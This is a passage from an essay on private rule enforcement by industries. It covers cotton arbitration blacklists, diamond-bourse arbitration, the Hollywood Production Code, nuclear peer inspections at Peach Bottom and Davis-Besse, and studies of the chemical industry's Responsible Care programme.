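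He has better evidence that a listing no longer did much harm. Listed firms, including some of the largest mills in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam, held most of the spinning capacity in those countries. Between 2007/08 and 2014/15, cotton use rose from 820,000 to 954,000 tons in Bangladesh, from 550,000 to 688,000 in Indonesia and from 245,000 to 819,000 in Vietnam, while it fell worldwide. Listed mills may have had to pay more or in advance, which national totals would not show. But firms with most of the capacity can hardly have been shut out of the market while their countries used more cotton.

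### Attempts to repair the blacklist

Farm Progress (2014) reported that some defaulters bought cotton under a new name or with the help of another firm. The Association set up a committee to look for shell companies. From 1 June 2014 it also barred members, on pain of expulsion, from trading with any firm that had a proven link to a defaulter. Boycotts often need such a threat against members, since each could profit by quietly selling to the excluded firm.

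The main part of the International Cotton Association's *List of Unfulfilled Awards Part One & Two* (2026) contained 654 firms in May 2026, after 21 additions and 16 removals since January. That is about a tenth fewer than Townsend unofficially counted in 2015, but still well above the number before the spike.

Merchants also looked for protection that did not depend on reputation. Some obtained deposits of 5 to 10 per cent from Asian mills, which reduces what a mill gains by defaulting. Joe Nicosia, head of cotton at Louis Dreyfus, the largest cotton merchant, said that arbitration was only "a middle phase" and that the company would take defaulters to court.

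Townsend blamed much of the trouble on a lack of shame. No Japanese firm and only three Korean ones were on the list, which he attributed to cultures where a listing is still humiliating. In many other countries, he wrote, people in the trade did not fully accept the arbitrators as neutral, because several Liverpool arbitrators worked repeatedly for the big merchants. The Association never published its awards, so defaulters could describe their cases however they liked. Townsend suggested publishing awards without names, much as the American merchants and mills had long done. He welcomed new rules that limited arbitrators to acting for the same party three times a year.

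Dan Nation, an executive at the American mill company Parkdale, offered a different explanation. He said American mills kept their promises or faced quick action in American courts, while foreign mills could default without penalty. Nation was complaining about competitors, and some American companies also ignored the Association's rulings. But the pattern fits his account, since the same price collapse hit everyone and the worst defaults were in countries where American merchants found awards hard to enforce. Reputation, rather than courts, could also explain the pattern, because American mills belonged to a small trade in which merchants and bankers all knew them.

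### Diamond dealers

Diamond dealers face a similar temptation even when prices are steady. They often take stones on credit, and the stones are small, hard to trace and valuable anywhere in the world, so a dishonest buyer could leave the country with them.

The New York Diamond Dealers Club is a members' trading hall, or bourse. When *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) described the club, it had 2,000 members and usually a waiting list. About 80 per cent of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a member's hands. Two dealers could make a binding contract with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche", which mean luck and blessing. Every member promised in advance to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators instead of to court. Members filed about 150 complaints a year and settled most of them, so only thirty to forty went to judgment.

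The club kept a case secret as long as the loser paid. After ten working days without payment, it posted the decision and the loser's photograph in the clubroom and informed the other bourses in the twenty-member world federation. Each bourse had agreed to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed. The club seldom expelled anyone, because an expelled dealer had nothing left to lose and might sue. It preferred suspension, which gave the dealer a reason to pay.

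The club's arbitrators, unlike the cotton board's, gave no reasons for their decisions. They could order a fine or a gift to charity. When a dealer accused another of stealing a stone and then remembered where he had put it, they ordered the accuser to apologize publicly and donate $50,000. Dealers told Bernstein that one reason to settle was that results were hard to predict and arbitrators tended to split the difference.

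Arbitration alone does not explain why a dealer about to retire would stay honest. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, points to family and religion. Dealers hope to pass the business to their children, who inherit the family's reputation, so even the last deal matters. Many of the cutters and brokers who handle other people's stones are ultra-Orthodox Jews, for whom taking part in their community is paramount. The club's arbitrators could also start proceedings in a rabbinical court, which had the power to ban a person from that community. According to an Independent Institute review of his later book, Richman asked a fairly poor man carrying millions of dollars' worth of untraceable stones why he did not run off with them, and the man replied, "Where would I go?"

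In *Ethnic Networks, Extra-legal Certainty and Globalisation*, Richman (2008) sets out his disagreement with Bernstein about why the private system exists. In Bernstein's account, traders leave the public courts because expert arbitrators are faster and more accurate, so many other industries could do the same. In Richman's, diamond dealers have no choice, because no court can reach a buyer who has taken the stones abroad. The drawback is that private enforcement shuts out newcomers who lack family or community ties. Very few other industries, perhaps none, would have to abandon the courts so completely. If Richman is right, the diamond trade shows that a trade can enforce its promises without courts, but not that most trades could.

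The success of Indian dealers supports Richman's emphasis on community. The Palanpuri Jains, a small religious group from Gujarat, expanded rapidly from the 1980s using their own family networks, and by 2008 cutters in India polished nine out of ten diamonds. Indians' share of the New York club's membership rose from 2 per cent in the late 1980s to about 15 per cent by 2006. Their arrival also made the system harder to run, because a rabbinical court's ban does not deter Jain dealers.

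### Why trust among diamond dealers weakened

Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reported that trust among diamond merchants had eroded, along with their confidence in the industry's arbitration. He drew lessons from this decline about the limits of reputation-based trade.

Some of the causes were already visible in 1992. Grading certificates, which the Gemological Institute of America began to issue in the late 1970s, let people with little expertise enter the market. Younger dealers knew their trading partners less well and more often put terms in writing. The mining company De Beers then controlled 80 to 85 per cent of the world's rough diamonds and rewarded dealers who followed its rules with better stones. By 2008 its share was about 65 per cent, which gave dealers more ways to buy without its approval. Gulati and Weidemaier (2017) ask in *Commerce Without Law* how far such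 monopolists help private enforcement work. They also note that close ethnic ties can let insiders capture a system and make it hostile to outsiders.

Some dealers distrusted arbitration between bourses. In *Arbitration Justice in Absentia*, the trade commentator Even-Zohar (2008) described a New York panel that ordered an Israeli dealer to pay $640,000 after a hearing he did not attend. The club said it had faxed him the new date. He said he had never received it, and that the debt belonged to his brother's company. Even-Zohar took no view on who owed the money, but he saw a "serious erosion" of trust between the bourses. He knew dealers who believed that New York and Israeli panels would always rule against a dealer from the other side. The world federation relies on each bourse to enforce the others' awards, which is difficult if members think those awards are biased. When arbitrators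 give no reasons, it is also hard for an honest panel to show that it was fair.

The Israeli exchange later handed disputes of $400,000 or more to a retired judge. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, reported hopes that a neutral judge would renew confidence in the system. However, National Jeweler's *Retired judge now to settle disputes at diamond exchange* quoted a spokeswoman who denied that any single case had prompted the change. The decline was uneven across exchanges, and a lawyer with long experience of these cases told JCK that the New York club had done a great job of restoring its tribunal's credibility.

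In April 2016 three diamond dealers went to the Israeli police, rather than the exchange's arbitrators, about a broker they had used. OCCRP's *Israel* (2016) put the possible fraud at $65 million and reported that it could bankrupt at least a dozen companies. If the allegations were true, the trade's gossip had not warned the victims in time.

### What courts still supplied

Even when these systems worked well, they relied on courts. Under New York law, a diamond dealer who won an arbitration could have a court confirm the award. The loser then owed an extra 15 per cent for the winner's legal costs, and the case became public. Concern for their reputation was enough to make most dealers pay before the winner went to court.

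Courts also refused to hear disputes that members had promised to arbitrate, so a dealer who expected to lose could not sue instead. They corrected unfair procedure too. A New York court threw out one of the diamond club's awards because of private communication with an arbitrator. Another New York court sent a case to an independent arbitrator after a letter in the club accused the plaintiff of sympathy for the Palestine Liberation Organization.

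The state sometimes supports a private system at an outsider's expense. When the Israeli firm Zvi Gal Diamonds went bankrupt, it quickly settled its debts to other dealers, and its diamonds were gone by the time a receiver arrived for its bank. The bank complained that the firm had favoured some creditors over others, and a Tel Aviv judge had to decide whether the exchange's by-laws or bankruptcy law took precedence. IDEX Online presents the ruling as evidence that the Israeli legal system respects the trade's arbitration.

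The main support for awards across borders is the New York Convention, the treaty that Leeson studied. A merchant who wins in Liverpool can use it to reach a mill's property in any country that has joined. The local judge cannot rehear the dispute and may refuse enforcement only on a few grounds, such as an invalid agreement to arbitrate, no proper notice to the loser, or conflict with the country's public policy.

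Court enforcement was too slow to replace the failing blacklist during the cotton defaults. Townsend expected the cases to take many years. The National Cotton Council complained that some governments seemed to be protecting their mills from enforcement, a particular worry where the state owned the mill. The Association lobbied governments to honour the Convention, and the American industry asked Washington to use trade preferences as leverage. Leeson may be right that most trade does not need court enforcement in ordinary years, but these traders wanted it once prices had moved far enough.

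### The antitrust risk of a boycott

A group that punishes cheats by refusing to trade with them may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include agreements among competitors to refuse to deal with someone. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members made expensive dresses and boycotted shops that sold copies of their designs. The Guild had its own tribunals to judge whether a dress was a copy. The Court held that the Guild's wish to stop copying did not excuse the boycott.

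The Court was more lenient in 1985, in a case about an office-supply retailers' buying cooperative that had expelled a member. It held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only if the group has market power or controls something its competitors need. Otherwise, judges apply the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Expulsion from a trade group deters cheating only if it hurts, but the more it hurts, the easier it is to argue that the group has market power. The Diamond Dealers Club was an obvious target for that argument because its members handled most of the country's rough diamonds. Posting a defaulter's photograph and letting dealers decide whether to trade with that person is probably easier to defend than forbidding the trade, as the cotton association's rules do.

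Richman's *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* applies the rule of reason to three New York diamond-trade cases, from 1952, 1983 and 2006. Some boycotts had nothing to do with unpaid debts. A 1951 suit challenged the club's refusal to deal with Germans after the Second World War, and the club then added a by-law warning members against anything that could look like a restraint of trade. The by-laws also let an expelled dealer reapply after two years. Bernstein suspects this rule was mainly a defence against lawsuits, since the club did not routinely readmit anyone under it.

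## Hollywood's Production Code, 1930 to 1968

From 1934 the large American film studios shut out films that broke the Production Code, a moral code they had written themselves, much as the diamond and cotton traders shut out people who had broken a promise. The Production Code, often called the Hays Code, is a useful test because its text stayed much the same from 1930 until 1956 while its enforcement changed a great deal. If films changed when the enforcement did, the code's wording cannot explain the change.

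### Why the studios wrote a code

In 1915 the Supreme Court ruled that films were a business without free-speech protection, so states and cities could cut or ban them. After 1921 seven states ran censorship boards, as did many towns. More than 60 per cent of the studios' domestic sales came from places with censors, according to Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. In 1922 the studios formed a trade association under Will Hays, a former postmaster general, largely to head off hostile laws. Sound then made censorship more expensive. A local board could cut a scene from a silent film, but a cut in an early sound print put the voices out of sync with the picture.

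The association adopted the code on 31 March 1930. Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher of film trade papers, had recruited a Jesuit priest, Daniel Lord, to draft it. Irving Thalberg, who ran production at MGM, wrote a much looser rival draft, arguing that the sole purpose of a commercial film was to entertain. The published text was a compromise that listed forbidden subjects and set out three principles, the first of which was that no film should lower its viewers' moral standards or win their sympathy for crime or sin.

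### Four years without a gatekeeper

Jason Joy, who administered the code for the association, could only advise. Studios chose whether to send him scripts and what to change. If Joy and a studio disagreed about a finished film, a "jury" of production heads from the member companies decided, and each juror might later want a lenient verdict on his own film.

At first the studios cooperated routinely, but by October 1930 Warner Bros. and its sister company First National were sending Joy neither scripts nor films. Maltby finds that studios generally cooperated more when they depended on neighbourhood theatres, where families went, and less when they were aiming at the big first-run theatres, which showed new films to mostly adult audiences and brought in 70 per cent of revenue. This is what one would expect if studios were following their customers rather than the code.

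The Depression increased the temptation to break the code. In 1932 MGM made *Red-Headed Woman*, whose heroine sleeps her way up the social ladder and ends up rich and unpunished, and Joy feared that other studios would try to outdo it. When Hays complained about sex pictures that August, the film executive Joe Schenck told him that producers would sooner drop the code than live up to it, even if every state then set up a censor. Joy left soon afterwards. He warned Hays that of the 111 films then in production, 24 of the most prominent dealt with illicit sex.

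Historians disagree about how far the studios ignored the code in these years. In his introduction to Primary Source Media's *Hollywood and the Production Code* (2006), a microfilm edition of the code office's files, Thomas Doherty writes of the code that the studios "brazenly defied its letter and spirit" almost at once. *More Sinned Against than Sinning* (Maltby, 2003) calls the idea of an unenforced code a myth. Maltby notes that earlier accounts of a lawless Hollywood relied on about 25 films, roughly 1 per cent of the studios' output, and that the files show Joy's office changing scripts throughout the period. Howard Hughes had to rework his gangster film *Scarface* four times before the association and New York's censors would pass it. By the end of 1931 the code had reduced outside censors' cuts by 30 to 50 per cent.

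The two accounts are largely compatible. Avoiding a censor's cut saved a studio money, so Joy's advice on details was worth taking even without a penalty. Giving up a profitable subject meant losing money, and studios seldom did it. The main exception was a ban on new gangster films, which the producers agreed to in September 1931 after the genre had led towns to set up new censorship boards. Joy complained that the studios then turned to sex as the next surest attraction.

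Enforcement tightened in stages, so July 1934 is not a clean dividing line.

| | March 1930 | September 1931 | July 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Voluntary submission | Compulsory submission | Compulsory submission |
| Finished films | Studio decides on changes | Office must approve | Office must approve, and a seal appears on every print |
| Appeals | Jury of rival producers | Jury, then the association's board | Board only |
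| Penalty | None | None | $25,000 fine |

### The boycott and the seal

By the end of 1932, nearly forty religious and educational organisations had called for federal regulation of films. The Roosevelt administration took office in March 1933 and was preparing to supervise whole industries. Hays used the threat of federal control to make the studios reaffirm the code that month. His staff stopped writing that a change "is recommended" and began writing that a scene "is inadmissible".

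Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist on Hays's staff, did not think this was enough. He took over most of the code's enforcement in August 1933, while secretly helping Catholic bishops plan a campaign against the industry that employed him. In April 1934 the bishops announced the Legion of Decency, whose supporters signed a pledge to avoid indecent films. Reason (2007) cites an estimate in the trade paper *Variety* that half of the country's 20 million Catholics could be counted on, and describes box-office losses from Boston to Los Angeles. Maltby found only one boycott of any size, in Philadelphia, where receipts reportedly fell by 40 per cent. Warner Bros., the last major studio resisting Breen, owned many theatres there. In Maltby's view, the organisers wanted to frighten producers and generate bad publicity without doing serious economic damage.

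At an emergency session on 13 June 1934, the association's board abolished the jury, renamed the enforcement office the Production Code Administration and put Breen in charge. All member companies agreed not to release a film without the office's seal. At the bishops' request the board added the $25,000 fine in July, but nobody ever tried to collect it, and Maltby thinks an attempt would probably have broken antitrust law.

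The promise about the seal mattered far more than the fine, because the companies that made the promise also owned the best theatres. According to the Supreme Court's later opinion in the *Paramount* case, the five largest studios had interests in about 17 per cent of American theatres in 1945, but in at least 70 per cent of the first-run theatres in cities of more than 100,000 people. A film without a seal could still play in small independent houses, as some cheap sensational films did, but a major studio that defied Breen would have lost the screens that earned most of its money.

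The industry also faced the threat of government control. Koppes's *Show Stoppers* describes the office as a business device that kept order in Hollywood and fended off that control. But the threat had existed since 1930, and Schenck had been willing to accept censorship in every state. The compulsory seal and the boycott were new in 1934, and they came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

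### How the office worked

Breen's staff had 72 hours to comment on a script. They had no formal power to reject one and could only refuse a seal to the finished film. By then the studio had spent its money, so producers took early warnings seriously. Writers left in lines they expected Breen to cut, hoping to keep others in exchange. When the director Josef von Sternberg described two characters having "a brief romantic interlude", Breen told him the office could help with a story about adultery, but not if he kept using that phrase.

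The office allowed films to show wrongdoing if the plot supplied "compensating moral values", which in practice meant that the guilty suffered. Filmmakers conveyed much else through hints. In *Dead End* (1937) a prostitute has a cough that could be tuberculosis, though viewers who knew the original play would realise that she had venereal disease. If anyone complained, the studio could deny that it had meant to suggest this.

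The association estimated that by 1938, 98 per cent of the films playing in American theatres had a seal. This shows that few films were shown without one, but not how strict the office was, since an office that approved everything could have reported the same figure.

### Evidence that films changed

Jia and Strömberg (2025), in *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production*, tested whether films became more moral by the code's standards. They used a regression-discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump around a known date, and compared American films with foreign ones. American films' compliance rose sharply after 1935 and stayed high for two decades. Filmmakers made cleaner films within each genre and also made fewer dramas and more Westerns and action films.

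To measure compliance, the economists had a language model score plot summaries from the film database IMDb. According to himaginary (2025), a Japanese blogger whose post shares the paper's title, *Baby Face* (1933), in which a woman uses seduction to get ahead and suffers no clear consequences, scored 2. *All About Eve* (1950), which condemns its scheming actress, scored 8. A plot summary leaves out most of what audiences saw and heard, including the hints that the code encouraged. The scores may also reflect the racy reputation of early-1930s films, which the model could have learned from later writing about them.

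The foreign comparison helps to rule out worldwide causes such as the arrival of sound, but it cannot rule out a change in American taste. RKO's *Little Women* came out in November 1933, before the seal existed, and was one of the year's biggest successes. RKO's head of distribution concluded that the public was hungry for something wholesome. Some of the shift would probably have happened without the seal.

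Audience taste is a poor explanation for what happened to old films, however. Re-releasing a film cost a studio very little, and after 1934 the studios applied to re-release many of their early-1930s pictures, so they probably expected people to come. Breen's office refused many of these films a seal, and the studios did not re-release them. Studios also reworked finished films at their own expense. Paramount re-edited the Mae West picture *It Ain't No Sin* and released it as *Belle of the Nineties*. In these cases the code made companies give up money they expected to earn, which is good evidence that it bound them.

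### What the code made studios do

A binding norm can still be a bad one. The code, for example, banned love stories between black and white characters. According to History Today's *Sex, Violence and Hollywood*, the clergy who had worked on the original draft protested strongly, but the clause stayed because southern censors would have cut such scenes.

Breen also used the office to keep politics off the screen. He objected to films with a villainous senator or dishonest policemen, and suggested replacing "capitalist" in one script with "lunatic" or something similar. Jia and Strömberg found that after the code took hold, leading characters were less likely to be women or working class, and films' political tone became more conservative. The code had no rule against women in leading roles, but female leads probably became rarer partly because many of the stories it discouraged, such as those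 about mistresses and divorce, had women at the centre.

### How the gate came open

The studios faced a greater antitrust risk than the diamond dealers had with their boycotts, because they controlled much of an entire industry. In July 1938 the Justice Department sued them, alleging among other things that they used the code to censor the whole industry and to stop smaller companies from competing with more adventurous films. An internal review then urged Breen's office to separate its rulings under the code from its advice on politics, and the association narrowed the office's remit. The lawsuit thus loosened the system ten years before the final judgment, and films on controversial subjects, such as *Confessions of a Nazi Spy*, became easier to make.

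In May 1948 the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Paramount Pictures* against the studios. It condemned block booking, which made theatres take a studio's films as a package, and sent the question of theatre ownership back to a lower court. Over the next decade, court orders and settlements separated the five largest studios from their theatres, which then no longer belonged to companies that had promised to honour the seal.

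The threat of censorship receded soon afterwards. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on *The Miracle*, a short Italian film, reversing its 1915 ruling and giving films constitutional protection as speech. A year later Otto Preminger made *The Moon Is Blue*, a comedy about a young woman with two suitors. Breen refused it a seal and the Legion of Decency condemned it, but United Artists, a member of the association, released it anyway and it made a profit.

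Members also got around the rule without openly defying it. Columbia had promised not to distribute unsealed films, but the promise did not mention subsidiaries, so in 1956 it bought a small distributor of foreign films. MGM released *Blow-Up* in 1966 under the name of a company it had created for the purpose. Some cotton defaulters have used shell companies in much the same way.

Geoffrey Shurlock, who succeeded Breen in 1954, mostly made concessions. In December 1956 the association lifted its outright bans on showing illegal drugs, abortion and kidnapping. In the mid-1960s the board overruled Shurlock's refusals to grant seals to *The Pawnbroker* and *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*. On 1 November 1968 the association replaced the code with age ratings, which gave audiences information about a film's content but left studios free to make it.

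Antitrust law ended the studios' control of the main theatres, but this was only one of several changes that weakened the code, and we can't tell from the history how much each contributed. Twenty years passed between the *Paramount* decision and the ratings. During that time television was taking the studios' audience, and foreign films were showing what American ones could not. The ruling on free speech came only a year before a member first successfully defied the code. Even if the studios had kept their theatres, they might have relaxed the code in the 1960s to win back customers. The evidence is stronger for the earlier period, when companies that controlled the main screens obeyed a rule that cost them money.

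### The broadcasters' code

The National Association of Broadcasters issued a similar code for American television in December 1951, hoping to avoid a proposed government advisory board. The code restricted profanity, irreverence and detailed depictions of crime, and limited advertising. About two-thirds of stations initially subscribed, and subscribers could display a seal on screen. Stations that stayed out could still broadcast, so the association never controlled access to audiences the way the film studios had.

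In 1979 the Justice Department sued over the advertising limits, arguing that they restricted the supply of commercial time and so raised its price. In 1982 a federal judge ruled that one of the limits, a ban on promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute, broke antitrust law. The rule was an agreement among competitors about what to sell, even though viewers may well have preferred fewer commercials. By early 1983 the association had abandoned the entire code, including the programme standards that the suit had not challenged.

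## Nuclear operators and chemical makers after their disasters

The film studios wrote their code to keep censors out of their business, whereas nuclear utilities and chemical companies wrote theirs because an accident at one company had damaged its whole industry. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the accident turned many Americans against every utility that ran a reactor, well managed or not. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies.

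King and Lenox call an industry's shared reputation a "reputational" commons, like a fishing ground that a few boats can ruin for the rest. Fishermen can save a fishing ground only by catching fewer fish, but a trade association can protect its industry's reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. Nash studied American trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public or the government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy, so these industries wanted to improve their image from the start.

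### The nuclear institute

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, and every company that ran a power reactor in the United States joined. The institute's main work is inspecting plants. Every two years or so, a team spends about two weeks at a plant, watching the control room and the maintenance crews. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other utilities, where they do the same jobs as the people they watch. They apply the institute's own standards, which are stricter than the law. The team then reports to the utility's chief executive at an "exit meeting", and the institute gives the plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5, which it called "marginal".

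The institute does not publish the ratings, but other utilities' chief executives hear them. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the institute's president presented them at a yearly meeting. An executive with a poorly rated plant had to sit among the people whose business that plant endangered. The book's title comes from an industry saying that each operator is a hostage of every other.

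A bad rating could also reach the utility's insurer. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, made access to evaluation reports a condition of cover and later considered the ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, stood behind all this. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

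### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The best-known test of the institute's power came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors. In January 1988 Zack Pate, the institute's president, sent the company's board a letter with a chronology of the case. Austin, a senior executive of the company, forwarded the letter to the regulator (Austin 1988). The chronology is the institute's version of events, but Austin disputed little of it and wrote that management accepted full responsibility.

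In December 1984 the institute's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the chief executive, James Everett, that supervisors were unwilling to correct staff and that plant managers expected head office to overturn strict measures. The institute returned a year later, sooner than usual, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that he sent another letter. In April 1986, after operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate the nuclear reaction, he met Everett privately.

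The NRC was also pressing the company. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty for violations that stemmed from errors by licensed operators, and in November its chairman met Everett. The company responded with one improvement programme in 1985 and a larger one in 1986. The institute's evaluation that October raised the plant's rating by a single grade, to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators slept on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to the utility's managers, without success. Nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that his own inspectors had known about the sleeping, and a team that arrives on an agreed date is unlikely to see it.

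The company blamed the operators and argued that head office could not be at fault, because its other nuclear plant, Limerick, was doing well. Pate answered that utilities staff a new plant with their proven people, so Limerick's record showed little about the whole company. In August 1987 he told a committee of the board that the recovery plan might well persuade the regulator to let the shut-down plant restart, but that the improvements were unlikely to last. At a public meeting in September, the NRC's commissioners also rejected the company's explanation. That month the institute rated the plant 5 again. When its team presented further findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about problems when he had just reorganised.

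In December Pate insisted on seeing the company's internal investigation, which consisted of about seven inches of interview records without any written conclusions. Witnesses described video games in the control room, rubber-band fights, and an occasion when everyone in the room was asleep. In his letter of 11 January 1988 Pate blamed the corporate leadership. He also asked the company to send copies to the insurer, to the other utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom, and to the chairman of the NRC.

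Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988), dated February, still included Everett's personal pledge to support reform. In May, Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, wrote that the plant needed substantial changes at all levels of the company. By September, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) was corresponding with a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette. The reactors stayed shut until 1989.

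King and Lenox mention that the institute has twice shown the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator then ordered a shutdown. At Peach Bottom, the shutdown came nine months before the letter. For more than two years before the order, the institute's ratings and private meetings had got the company no further than a 4, although the insurer was entitled to every report. The regulator's fine had not worked either. After the shutdown, the institute kept pressing for changes at head office while the company tried to get the plant reopened with fewer changes. The institute did influence the company, but only after the state had stopped it from operating.

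### Whether reactors became safer

American reactors did improve. By the industry's own figures, the median reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors also produced a larger share of their maximum possible output, which rose from about 56 per cent in 1980 to 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to the federal Energy Information Administration.

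It is impossible to say how much of this the institute caused. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly all firms in concentrated industries tend to adopt a programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. The same problem arises here because every operator joined the institute, so there are no non-members to compare. The regulator also changed its own demands in the same years, with new rules on control rooms, operator training and emergency plans. In the 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and idle reactors became more expensive for their owners. Any of these changes could have reduced shutdowns without peer inspections.

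The indicators also leave something out, because a plant can run steadily while a serious fault develops.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped over. Beside it they found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless lining. The lining held the reactor's pressure, though it was not designed to. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, called the incident the most serious safety issue in American nuclear power since Three Mile Island.

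The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* gives much of the explanation. The plant cut its engineering staff from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. At least eleven times, its managers postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. During the 2000 refuelling, workers removed the cleaning equipment after one day, partly to keep to the schedule, while acid deposits were still on the lid.

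Another private body, the joint owners' group for utilities with reactors of the same make, described in 1993 how a leaking tube could corrode the lid. It assumed that routine inspections would find the leak in time. The group never checked whether its members carried out the work it had promised the regulator, and some of Davis-Besse's engineers had not read its report.

The institute's evaluations are confidential, so it is harder to establish what it had found beforehand, but there is some indirect evidence. In 1994, after the advocacy group Public Citizen had raised concerns about the two sets of evaluations, the NRC compared its own assessment of Davis-Besse with the institute's and judged them "in substantial agreement". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the NRC announced in April 2002 that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers,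 on the same day that it reported how far the corrosion had reduced safety margins. The task force found that assessments of the plant's safety performance had been ineffective.

The institute did not get the plant's staff to clean and properly examine the lid in those years, whatever it told them. The regulator did little better. It wanted the tubes inspected by the end of 2001 and drafted an order to close the plant, but then let it run until mid-February. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* records a fine of more than $5 million. The two inspectorates reinforced each other at Peach Bottom, which had a bad reputation with both, but at Davis-Besse the second inspectorate was little protection because it saw the plant much as the first did.

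### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. Every member had to adopt it. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than a hundred management practices on subjects from emergency planning to the transport of chemicals.

The codes described the procedures a company should have but did not set the results it should achieve. A member had to pursue "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but could decide how much. King and Lenox note that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association. One member of the association's board described the approach as a velvet glove without an iron fist. By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling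 short, partly because of antitrust law.

King and Lenox suspected that such a programme would attract poor performers in search of cover.

To test this, they used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which larger factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. They gave more weight to chemicals for which a smaller spill triggers an emergency report, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of each size and branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. The data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990.

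Members were larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than the size and type of their plants would predict. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a method that in effect compares each firm only with itself. This is a weak test, because it can detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

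The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in these years. Non-members reduced theirs faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it, a benefit that comparing members with non-members would miss.

### Pollution and accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox did not correct for selection in this study's main comparison, and that they estimated plants' size from a production figure that factories report very unreliably. For example, a plant whose output fell by a fifth might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

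They addressed the first problem by looking for something that pushes a company to join but has no direct effect on the plant in question. Suppose local regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, all of its plants become members, including one in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey does not by itself reduce pollution in Louisiana, so if pollution there is different when pressure elsewhere makes membership more likely, membership is probably the cause. The method fails if what a company learns at one plant spreads to its others.

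*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants owned by members of Responsible Care emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of cuts. An earlier draft with a smaller sample found no average effect on pollution per employee, and found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in only some versions of the analysis. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but none of these studies found that members polluted less on average.

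The same two economists found nearly the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent.

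That figure depends heavily on the correction for selection. Slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give raw rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year for members and 1.12 for other plants, so members looked worse. The model nevertheless finds that the programme reduced accidents, because it estimates that members would have had 4.31 without it, almost four times the actual rate for non-members. Members may have been that much more dangerous to begin with, but 304 accidents are limited evidence for so large a difference. The estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is weaker than the usual standard, and the model found no significant effect on fatal accidents alone. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly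 30 per cent, which seems easier to believe.

The correction also reversed the pollution result. In the earlier draft, air pollution per employee fell during the 1990s by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and 2.6 per cent a year at other plants, figures that an association could have published as proof of success.

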